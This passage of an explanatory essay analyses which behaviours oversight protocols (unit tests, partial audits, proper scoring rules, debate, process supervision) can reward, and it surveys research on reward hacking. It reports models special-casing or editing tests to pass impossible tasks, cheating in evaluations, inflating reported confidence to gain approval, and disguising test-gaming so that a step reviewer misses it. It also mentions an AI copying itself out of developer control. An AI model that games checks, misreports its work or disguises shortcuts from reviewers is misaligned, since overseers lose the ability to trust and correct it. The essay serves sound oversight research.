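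The number of bits revealed also depends on how often the AI already chooses each behaviour. Suppose that after training under the audit, the AI repairs the bug 98 percent of the time, with T and N at 1 percent each. The audit then reveals only about 0.016 bits, because the overseer could have guessed the answer, but the audit's incentivizable set has not changed. A protocol that worked perfectly would reveal zero bits, because the overseer would already know what the AI had chosen.

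Even if one record reveals more bits than another whatever the odds of each policy, it may not be able to incentivize more. Suppose the AI can consult an engineer on every fix, on no fix, or on the riskier half, and a log shows whether it consulted on one randomly chosen fix. If the three policies are equally likely, the log reveals 0.667 bits. Compare a very poor classifier that names the AI's policy with probability 0.34 and each of the other two with probability 0.33, revealing about 0.00014 bits. The log reveals more than the classifier at any odds that leave some doubt about the policy. Yet the log cannot incentivize the middle policy, whose probability of a "consulted" entry is the average of the other two, because its expected reward is then also the average of theirs. The classifier can incentivize it, since a reward of 1 whenever the classifier names the middle policy gives that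 policy an expected reward 0.01 higher than the others.

### The reward gap

Even a slight private preference can outweigh a reward lead of 0.01, and noisy training may fail to pick up a lead that small. The size of the reward gap therefore matters as well as its existence, but the size is meaningful only once the designer has fixed a scale for the rewards.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the audit allows a gap of at most 0.1, because two rewards can differ by at most 1 and can differ only in the tenth of cases that the engineer reads. The tests allow a gap of 1 for N, through a rule that assigns a reward of 1 for failing and 0 for passing.

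The largest possible gap has a general formula. For any weighted average q of the other behaviours' distributions, b's lead over q is

Σ (P(x | b) − q(x)) · r(x), summed over all records x.

The rule that maximizes b's lead in expected reward over q gives a reward of 1 for records that are more likely under b than under q, and 0 for the rest. This lead is the total variation distance between the two distributions. No rule can give b a larger lead over all the other behaviours than its distance from the nearest weighted average of their distributions. By the minimax theorem, a standard result on two-player games, a single rule achieves that lead over all of them at once. So the weighted-average test checks whether this distance is above zero, and the distance is the largest reward gap a rule can achieve over all the other behaviours.

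Suppose the company requires a gap of at least 0.2. The 10 percent audit then incentivizes nothing, while the tests still incentivize N. This reverses the ranking, but the company gains little because it doesn't want N. The table also includes a 20 percent audit and a combination in which the company tests every fix and audits 10 percent of them.

| Protocol | Bits revealed | Accuracy in naming the behaviour | Incentivizable with any gap | Incentivizable with a gap of at least 0.2 |
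|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on every fix | 0.918 | 67% | N | N |
| Audit of 10% | 0.158 | 40% | F, T, N | none |
| Audit of 20% | 0.317 | 47% | F, T, N | F, T, N |
| Tests on every fix and audit of 10% | 0.985 | 70% | F, T, N | N |

The gap between F and T stays at 0.1 when the company runs the tests alongside the audit. To widen it, the company has to audit more often or let the rewards vary more. If it allowed a penalty of 9 for a discovered T and still paid up to 1 for F, the range of rewards would be ten times as wide and the gap would be 1. Holmstrom (1979) remarks in a footnote to *Moral hazard and observability* that an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough if the check reveals the action exactly and the employer may impose high penalties.

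### Why the ranking is partial

Two protocols may each incentivize a behaviour that the other cannot. For example, a scanner could look for the three test dates in the new code, flagging T every time and never flagging F or N. It could incentivize only T, while the tests can incentivize only N, so neither protocol's set of incentivizable behaviours contains the other's. Each check reveals 0.918 bits, and neither can incentivize F on its own. Together, they give each behaviour a distinct record, so they can incentivize all three.

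The Blackwell order is also partial, and it leaves unranked many pairs that look easy to rank. *Blackwell Boundaries* describes a monitor that watches for two kinds of failure. It identifies the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.8 when they occur, and otherwise issues a report drawn at random from a fixed mix. Another monitor uses the same mix but detects the failures with probabilities 0.39 and 0.1. It is worse at detecting both, yet its reports are not a garbling of the first monitor's. A garbling would have to randomly relabel many reports of the second failure and leave reports of the first almost unchanged, all without changing the mix. By the weighted-average test, however, both monitors can incentivize all three behaviours (no failure and each kind of failure) if rewards are unlimited. They differ only in the gaps they allow.

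Comparing protocols by their incentives therefore calls for a less demanding order than Blackwell's. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) provides several, based on the idea that a record matters to a worker only through the expected payments it makes possible. In the terms used here, each protocol lets the designer produce certain lists of expected rewards, with one number per behaviour. The tests can produce any list in which F and T have the same number, while the audit can produce any list. If one protocol's lists include all of another's, it can incentivize everything the other can, because the same list leads the worker to choose the same behaviour under either protocol.

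Xia proves that, with unlimited payments, this inclusion is also necessary for one record to implement at least as much as another in every employment problem, whatever the worker's actions and costs. The theorem lets the worker break ties in the employer's favour, but the half that matters here also holds for strict optimality. The theorem ranks the audit above the tests, which the Blackwell order cannot do because neither record is a garbling of the other. The tests never separate F from T, and an unaudited case gives no information about whether the tests would have passed.

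Capping the rewards shrinks the lists. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tests can still give F and T an expected reward of 1 and N a reward of 0, but the audit cannot, because the expected rewards of any two behaviours differ by at most 0.1 under it. The audit can still separate F from T slightly, which the tests cannot do, so neither protocol ranks above the other under a cap. Xia proves that the order for capped payments is stricter than the one for unlimited payments, and that Blackwell's order is stricter still. Blackwell's is the strictest because a decision maker may have many actions to choose among after seeing a record, while an employer picks only one number, the payment.

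### Precedents in economics

Economists reached these questions through the employment contract. Holmstrom considered an employer who pays by results and can also obtain a signal about the worker's effort. His main theorem, now known as the informativeness principle, is that a costless signal can make both parties strictly better off if and only if it contains information about the worker's action that the results do not. For example, a machine repairman's pay might depend on how long the machine runs. If the employer can tell which part broke, the repairman should earn more when that part was outside his control. Holmstrom concludes that even the most casual supervision has some value.

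The principle compares results alone with results plus a signal, so the richer record always includes the poorer one. Neither the tests nor the audit includes the other, so the bits example does not contradict the principle. The benefit Holmstrom describes also depends on the worker disliking risk, because a better signal lets the employer motivate the same effort while exposing the worker to less of it. An AI trained on average reward does not need this protection from risk. Holmstrom points out that the principle does not measure how valuable a signal is, and suggests that in general signals can be compared only by Blackwell's method. According to Xia, Holmstrom wrote in 1982 that it was still unknown whether employers need so strict a standard. Xia's orders show that they do not, and *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) likewise calls the Blackwell order too strong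 for this purpose.

One of Xia's examples resembles the choice between tests and audits. A firm wants a worker to aim for one of two outcomes and can base pay on either of two measures. The first is always available and is right 70 percent of the time. The second gives a result only half the time, and that result is right 80 percent of the time. If the worker cares only about average pay, the firm spends 3.5 with the first measure and about 2.7 with the second. If the worker dislikes risk (in the example, the worker values money by its square root), the firm spends 17.5 with the first and about 17.8 with the second, so the first is cheaper. For an AI, the cost of the reward is irrelevant, but the cap on it may matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first measure allows a gap in expected reward of 0.4 between the two outcomes, and the second allows 0.3. The better measure therefore depends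 on the worker's attitude to risk and on whether the limit is the budget or the cap.

A second line of work concerns people who deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a partner who seems to have cheated. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that the set of payoffs they can sustain in equilibrium expands when their shared signal of what the players did becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense. This parallels the result on noisy copies, except that the incentive comes from future cooperation instead of rewards.

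*On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) extends this point to two arrangements that the Blackwell order leaves unranked. Players either always see a signal that is sometimes wrong or only sometimes see a more accurate one. For very patient players, the occasional signal supports at least as much as the constant one, because they can ignore the periods without a signal and punish more harshly when one arrives. For impatient players, this advantage can disappear. Patience has the same effect here as a wide range of rewards has on the audit.

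Kim and Obara also cite models in which better information does harm. In one, players see a public signal about future conditions before they act, and making that signal more accurate can shrink the set of sustainable payoffs. In another, greater transparency makes it harder for firms to collude to keep prices high. The guarantee for noisy copies does not cover models like these, where the information reaches the players themselves and changes what they can profitably do.

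### An experiment that measures incentives

Most experiments on debate have measured judge accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, whose OpenTrust example showed how a judge can be accurate even when the protocol creates no incentive at all, also object that earlier studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer the experimenter assigns at random. Finding that debate makes judges more accurate then amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

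They call their own measure, an AI's extra score for defending the true answer instead of the false one, the agent score difference. They tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, each paired with a plausible wrong answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. The AIs doing the arguing were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. They compared four kinds of protocol:

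- NaiveJudge: the judge answers alone, and the AI scores well if it agrees.
- Propaganda: the judge reads one argument for one answer. This stands in for ordinary training on human feedback.
- Consultancy: the judge reads an argument for one answer and can question the AI.
- Debate: two AIs defend opposite answers, either in turn or simultaneously.

The published scores use a quadratic rule instead of logarithms, to avoid infinite values. Under this rule, the agent score difference is twice the gap between the probability the judge gives the true answer when an AI defends it and the probability the judge gives the false answer when an AI defends that one. If an AI's reward is the probability the judge gives its answer, half the agent score difference is therefore how much more reward it gets for honesty than for lying. The judge score in the last column, where zero is perfect, assumes an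 AI that tends to argue for whichever answer gets it more reward.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Implied reward gap | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.158 to −0.142 |
| NaiveJudge | 1.235 | 0.62 | −0.238 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | 0.61 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.14 to 0.18 | −0.629 to −0.545 |

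Debate did best on both measures. But NaiveJudge comes close on incentives even though its judge hears from no AI, so most of the incentive under debate may reflect what the judge already knew about school mathematics. NaiveJudge and Propaganda give almost the same incentives, yet the judge does noticeably worse after reading Propaganda's argument. The two measures therefore diverge in real data, and in the opposite direction from OpenTrust.

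Consultancy's poor result is harder to explain. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that questioning the AI gives it more chances to mislead the judge, or at least a judge as weak as GPT-4o-mini. They also found that more persuasive AIs had a stronger incentive to be truthful under debate and Propaganda, but they found no clear pattern under consultancy. Extra turns of debate made no significant difference, perhaps because the problems were too simple to need them.

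They acknowledge several limits. The trial was small, and the models date from 2024. A model told to lie may not resemble a capable AI that lies of its own accord. Oversight is also meant for questions whose answers the experimenters don't know, but this method requires them to know the answers in advance.

A more basic problem is that an average can hide questions on which lying scores better. Suppose honesty scores 0.8 more than lying on ninety questions and 0.2 less on the other ten. The average lead is 0.7, about what debate achieved. But an AI that can recognise those ten questions earns most by lying on them and telling the truth on the rest, so honesty on every question is not strictly optimal. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose studying worst cases in future work, because a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI copy itself out of the developer's control.

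### Is a larger set any better?

The audit can incentivize F, but it can also incentivize T, which nobody wants. The ability to incentivize T does no harm in itself, because the designer chooses the reward rule and can leave T unrewarded. The tests can incentivize fewer behaviours, but this doesn't protect the company from T, because T ties with F under the tests and training can easily produce it anyway.

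Still, the objection is right that the number of behaviours a protocol can incentivize doesn't determine how useful it is. A protocol that could incentivize T and N but not F would have a larger set than one that could incentivize only F, but it would be useless for the billing bug. A larger set is a reliable advantage only if it contains the smaller one and the designer might want one of the additional behaviours. Once the company has settled on F, it should ask whether F is in the set and how large a gap the protocol allows.

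The worry is more serious in repeated games. By Kandori's theorem, revealing more expands the whole set of equilibrium payoffs, and the new equilibria may include bad ones that the players could end up in. A designer who relies on two AIs reaching the right equilibrium may face this problem. It doesn't arise when the designer has made one behaviour strictly optimal for a single AI.

Another version of the objection is that a suitable reward rule may exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose the record is the complete new code of the billing software. F, T and N all leave different code, so the record reveals the full 1.585 bits, ranks at the top of the Blackwell order and can incentivize anything. But an overseer who cannot tell a sound repair from a disguised special case cannot find the required rule, because it rewards one text and not another, and the overseer doesn't know which.

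The Blackwell order ignores this difficulty because it doesn't count the computation that garbling takes. The definition of the incentivizable set can account for it by allowing only reward rules that the overseer can apply. The result on noisy copies can then fail, because the overseer may be able to apply the right rule to a short summary but not to the full text, even though the summary is a garbling of the text. For the same reason, an audit by an engineer who understands the code can incentivize more than the code itself. Debate is useful for this reason too. A debate about a program may reveal nothing that isn't already in the program, and debate theorists study how few bits of the exchange a judge has to read.

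### Information for other purposes

A record has uses besides setting rewards. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish oversight used in training, which is meant to make honesty the AI's best policy, from oversight used to catch a finished model when it does something wrong. In the second role, the overseer wants to know what happened, so a record that cannot incentivize F may still be very useful. For example, if the company has to identify the fixes where the AI did nothing, the tests do so perfectly, while the audit of 10 percent misses nine in ten.

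For this purpose, the right measure of a record is how much it improves the decision, and a record that reveals more bits can improve it less. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, a hidden state takes one of three values and the decision-maker chooses between two actions. One action has a payoff of 1 if the state is the second value, the other has a payoff of 1 if it is the third, and all other payoffs are 0. One record reveals 0.66 bits about the state and leads to an average payoff of 3/8, while another reveals only 0.31 bits and leads to an average of 1/2. Much of the information in the first record goes to identifying the first value, for which both actions have a payoff of 0.

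*Blackwell Boundaries* gives an example closer to AI oversight. An agent is equally likely to be honest or to be deviating in one of two ways. The overseer sees one of two signals and then either lets the agent continue or audits it. Continuing is worth 2 if the agent is honest, and auditing is worth 1 if it isn't. Under the first monitoring system, the probability of signal 1 is 1/2 for an honest agent, 1/5 for one deviation and 4/5 for the other. Under the second system, these probabilities are 1/2, 2/5 and 11/15.

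The first system does better on every measure of relative entropy, which reflects how easily repeated observations distinguish one kind of agent from another. But the two deviations shift its signal by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a single signal gives no information about whether the agent is honest. The overseer's average payoff under this system is 2/3, the same as with no monitoring. The second system raises it to 32/45, or about 0.71, because signal 1 is slightly more common among deviating agents than among honest ones.

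Neither system can make honesty strictly optimal on a single task, because in both systems the honest agent's probability of 1/2 lies between the probabilities of the two deviations. The second system is useful if the overseer must decide what to do about an existing agent, but it would be a poor basis for training one.

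## Outcome checks

An outcome check depends only on results, so behaviours that produce the same distribution of results always tie, as F and T do under the tests-only check. A behaviour can therefore be strictly optimal only if no other behaviour produces the same distribution.

More tests split the groups further, but seldom completely. Suppose one repair to the billing software applies the full leap-year rule and another treats every fourth year as a leap year. The two agree on every date from 1901 to 2099, so no test in that range can separate them. No test of the software can separate behaviours that differ only in method. An AI that reads customers' private messages while making a correct repair delivers the same software as one that doesn't, so only a check on its steps could treat the two differently.

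Within these limits, an outcome check can incentivize a surprising range of behaviours, especially when the AI has to commit to a statement that the overseer later checks against the outcome.

### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose the AI must state a probability r that its fix is correct, and the company later learns whether it is (y = 1) or isn't (y = 0). The company wants r to equal p, the probability the AI actually assigns, which the company cannot see. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, gives a reward of −(r − y)². Its expected value is

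−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when r = p, so an honest report is strictly optimal for any p. If p is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an average score of −0.16, compared with −0.20 for reporting 1 and −0.25 for reporting 0.5.

The company never learns p and cannot tell from a single outcome whether 0.8 was the right number. The incentive depends on the exact form of the rule. If the company penalised the distance between r and y instead of its square, an AI with p = 0.8 would do best by reporting 1.

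A score is called proper if it makes the honest report at least as good as any other, and strictly proper if it makes the honest report uniquely best. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives another strictly proper score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Developers already use this score to train language models to predict text. The paper also restates a general method for building a strictly proper score from any strictly convex (bowl-shaped) curve over the possible probabilities. The score for a report r is the height, at the actual outcome, of the tangent drawn at r. An AI that believes p therefore has an expected score equal to that tangent's height at p. Since each tangent lies below the curve except where it touches it, this height is greatest when the AI reports p.

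A small misreport can reduce the reward very little. Under the Brier score, misreporting a probability by 0.1 worsens the expected score by 0.01, and misreporting it by 0.01 worsens the score by 0.0001, so a slight preference for sounding confident is enough to shift the report a little.

### What no single outcome can elicit

Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if some score, computed from a report and one outcome, is best in expectation only when the report is the property's true value. Squared error is such a score for the mean, but none exists for the variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread around the mean.

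Suppose a score elicits the variance of an outcome. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does one that is certain to be 1, so reporting 0 must score higher than reporting 1/4 in both cases. If the outcome is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected score of each report is the average of its scores in the two certain cases, so reporting 0 still scores higher. But the variance is now 1/4, so the honest report has the lower expected score, which contradicts the assumption.

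By the same averaging argument, if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them has that value too. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) credits this condition to Osband in 1985. The condition is necessary for elicitability but not sufficient. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) cites a proof that the mode, or most likely value, satisfies it but isn't elicitable.

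The designer can get around the problem by asking a different question. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) notes that the variance can be calculated from two elicitable quantities, the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square. Recording two independent outcomes from the same distribution also works, because half their squared difference equals the variance on average, and the designer can score a reported variance against it.

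### Making "I don't know" the best answer

An AI that isn't sure of an answer can guess or abstain. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive to guess is one reason language models keep stating plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

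They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is the confidence the designer wants before the AI answers. The expected score of answering becomes

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

while abstaining still earns 0. Answering is strictly better when p is above t, abstaining is strictly better when p is below t, and the two tie at t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). An AI that is 60 percent confident would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and should abstain.

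Both rules use the same record of whether each answer was correct, wrong or "I don't know", and differ only in how they reward it. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore fails here because of its reward rule, whereas no reward rule could have helped the tests-only check on the billing bug.

A follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how much the choice of scoring rule matters in practice. It tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a self-check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the scores for the same responses under both rules.

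| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with self-check | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 1 and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who selects for accuracy would drop the self-check from all four models, and one who penalises errors would keep it.

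Models also change their behaviour when the prompt states the rule. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent of the questions correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When told to always make its best guess, it answered 21.8 percent correctly and 76.7 percent wrongly.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that an incentive to abstain below 75 percent confidence is of limited use to an AI that can't tell how confident it should be. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models scored below zero without the self-check when the prompt announced a penalty of 3 or 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Training may help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning and found that moderate values significantly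 reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Penalties for errors work only if the check catches the errors. Special-casing the tests (T) passes, so no penalty for failing can reach it.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts with *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that models cannot pass honestly. They adapted the tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source projects, and LiveCodeBench, which has short algorithmic exercises. In each task they altered a test so that it contradicted the written description, for instance by requiring a function to report that 7 is not prime. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had broken the instructions.

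GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong expected value, and 54 percent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong expected value. Some models edited the test files. Others special-cased the tests, made a function return different results on successive calls, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

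The exact rates are uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the altered test file was broken in 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks of the first kind and 66 of the 348 of the second. *EvilGenie* (2025) notes that many of the reported cheats are corrections of a wrong test, which is less worrying than cheating on a problem the model could have solved. These tasks also create a stronger incentive to cheat than the billing bug does. F and T score the same when the tests are sound, but only the shortcut passes on an impossible task, so a reward for passing would make cheating strictly better than honest work.

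On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent when told to stop and report flawed tests. Strict wording helped less on SWE-bench, where Zhong and colleagues also let models end the task by flagging it for a human. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and OpenAI o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A flag adds a third result to pass and fail, and a designer could reward it just as Kalai and colleagues would reward "I don't know".

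On solvable tasks, researchers have to look for differences that the original tests missed. In SpecBench, the visible tests cover each feature separately and the hidden ones combine features. Zhao and colleagues report that every frontier agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, while the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and stronger models had smaller gaps. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing hidden tests doesn't prove that a model gamed the visible ones, since it may have made a mistake. The distinction matters little for incentives, because the visible tests reward a mistaken program as much as a sound one.

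METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used human judgement instead of hidden tests. It asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench problems, along with human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human fixes. After METR adjusted for that strictness, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Some reviewers objected to style, which the tests didn't measure, but others found that the fix broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Unlike human developers, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

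Better tests catch some of these failures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote tests for neglected parts of the code, then generated plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20 percent) of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed. An earlier study of three systems, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that only 7.8 percent of passing fixes were wrong.

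Stricter tests can also reject good work. Before its main evaluation, SWE-ABS revised or removed new tests in 53 of 500 tasks because they depended on details of one reference solution. OpenAI has found the same fault in tests that came with the original projects. If a sound repair fails an over-specific test that a special case passes, the check ranks T above F, which can be a worse incentive than a tie.

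Sometimes an AI gets the right result in a problematic way. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. An AI auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successes, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A company that wants its billing fixed might not mind, but the score badly overstates the model's ability.

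Cheating can make such measurements almost meaningless. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was estimating how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. According to The Decoder, METR considers neither figure reliable.

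### When the AI can write its own record

An AI that edits the test files changes the record as well as the software. If it can write any result, it can reproduce the record of every honest behaviour without doing the work. Each honest behaviour is then in the same group as a forgery, so no reward rule can make the honest behaviour strictly optimal.

The remedy is to restrict what the AI can access. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them, but they could still special-case the test inputs or redefine how values were compared. This restriction helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, because tests are also useful for honest programming.

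### When a prediction changes the event

The derivation of the Brier score assumed that p stays fixed as the report varies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who stated outright that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Forecasts that influence the event are called performative.

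Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers act on the forecast, so if the AI announces probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are each accurate once announced. Under the Brier score, the AI expects −0.09 from announcing 0.1 or 0.9 and −0.24 from announcing 0.6, so among accurate forecasts it does better with those that leave less uncertainty. Its highest expected score, −0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, since the actual probability is then 0.946, and announcing it helps to destroy the bank.

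Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score removes the problem entirely, because for each one there are situations where only one forecast is accurate but a different forecast scores higher. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a score that keeps the error as small as desired. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. They also find that some training methods avoid the incentive. If each round of training fits the AI to the outcomes of the previous round's forecasts, treating those outcomes as given, the AI can settle only on forecasts that remain accurate once made.

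An AI that predicts the success of its own work has even more influence over the event. If the company rewarded it only by the Brier score, the AI could leave the bug alone, report probability 0 and earn a perfect score. Adding 1 point for a correct fix solves this. The expected reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² = p² − (r − p)²,

so the AI gains from making success more likely and from reporting its chances honestly.

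The company will probably want to use the report as well, perhaps by installing a fix without review if the AI reports at least 90 percent confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) show in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that an AI that gains from approval can then do better by misreporting its confidence. Under the Brier score, an AI that is 70 percent confident loses 0.2² = 0.04 on average by claiming 90 percent, so it will inflate its report if approval is worth more than that. If the chance of approval instead rises in direct proportion to the report, the AI gains from inflating its report at any confidence below 100 percent, not only near a threshold. With a weight of 1 on the Brier score and 0.2 on approval, its best report is 10 percentage points above its true confidence, capped at 100 percent.

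### Late and missing outcomes

The company can't confirm that the billing fix works until the next leap day, in February 2028, and it can't wait that long to train its AI. It has to reward something it can observe sooner, and any behaviour that looks as good as F by that substitute measure also belongs in F's group.

Outcomes that arrive only sometimes are less of a problem if their arrival doesn't depend on what the AI did. As with the 10 percent audit, the reward gap shrinks but the best behaviour stays the same.

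The incentive changes when the behaviour affects which outcomes are discovered. Customers complain about being overcharged but rarely about being undercharged. If the company rewards a lack of complaints, software that undercharges everyone in leap years does as well as a correct repair, and software that undercharges all year round may do better.

For questions whose answers never become known, Lovén and colleagues point to peer prediction methods, which score each report against the reports of others. These methods can make honesty an equilibrium, but an AI's best report then depends on what it expects the other AIs to say. The overseer could instead ask a person to judge the answer, but this rewards the AI for whatever that person finds convincing.

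## Process supervision

Researchers use "process supervision" to mean two ways of rewarding an AI. In the first, the overseer scores the steps that the AI wrote down. In the second, the overseer scores each action by forecasting how useful it will be, and the actual result never affects the reward for that action. The first method gives the overseer a richer record, while the second can change which rewards count towards which actions without changing the record.

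### Adding the steps to the record

An overseer who sees both the steps and the outcome can incentivize everything that an overseer who sees only the outcome can, because they can always ignore the steps. They can also tell apart behaviours that lead to the same outcome, such as repairing software correctly with or without reading customers' private messages. An overseer who scores only the steps might not be able to incentivize everything that one who scores the outcome can, because plausible steps can end in software that doesn't work.

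Suppose a reviewer reads the AI's steps on the billing bug, flags special-casing (T) 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags a real repair (F) 5 percent of the time. The company gives a reward of 1 for unflagged work and 0 for flagged work or for doing nothing (N). F then earns 0.95 on average, T earns 0.20 and N earns 0, so F has a reward gap of 0.75. No rule with rewards between 0 and 1 can produce a larger gap, because 0.75 is the total variation distance between the records of F and T. The perfect engineer who reads one fix in ten could achieve a gap of only 0.1, far smaller than that of this fallible reviewer who reads everything.

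But the 80 percent applies to T as the AI currently writes it up, and the AI can choose to write it up differently. Let D be a disguised version of T, in which the AI special-cases the tests but describes the work as an ordinary repair. If the reviewer flags D 10 percent of the time, F's gap shrinks to 0.05, and at 5 percent F and D tie.

If the reviewer flags D only 3 percent of the time, D earns 0.97 and beats F, and no other reward rule can help. F's 5 percent chance of a flag lies between D's 3 percent and T's 80 percent, so its distribution over records is a weighted average of theirs, with about 97 percent of the weight on D. F's expected reward is therefore the same weighted average of theirs under any rule, and it can't exceed both. Rewarding flags, for example, would favour T. So the company needs to know how often the reviewer catches the best disguise the AI can find, and it can't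 infer this from a high detection rate on ordinary cheating.

### Step labels in mathematics

The early experiments used mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured both final-answer error, where the answer is wrong, and trace error, where the reasoning is wrong. Outcome feedback was enough to reduce final-answer error to a low level, and it needed fewer labels than process feedback. Achieving low trace error required process feedback or something that approximated it.

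The incentive analysis predicts this, since an outcome check gives bad reasoning that reaches the right answer the same score as sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process feedback otherwise. They add that in fields such as education, the reasoning may matter for its own sake.

*AutoPRM* (2024) describes a labelling process in which annotators read the question, a standard solution and the model's solution, then mark the first step with a significant error. It follows Uesato and colleagues in defining this as a step that is wrong or that makes it impossible to reach the correct solution without revising that step. Steps before the error count as correct and later ones as incorrect.

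In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used the method to train a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is right. They had people check every step of the training solutions and rewarded the verifier for predicting those judgements. Earlier verifiers had learned from automatic checks of the final answer (outcome supervision). According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), process supervision improved performance by about 8 percent over outcome supervision. The extra training took roughly 0.001 percent of the computing used for pre-training, not counting the human labour.

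This experiment rewarded the verifier, not the model writing the solutions. The 8 percent result therefore shows that step labels help a verifier recognise good solutions, but not what would happen if a model trained against the verifier's scores and could search for solutions that the verifier overrates.

Later work has found problems of that kind. *VeriGate* (2026) says that process reward models, which score individual steps, help training identify the steps responsible for success, but warns that an AI optimized directly on their scores can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models often fail on problems harder than those in two standard collections, and that on these harder problems they do worse than a general language model prompted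 to criticise each step. Researchers have still extended the method to science and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to the written procedures of biology experiments.

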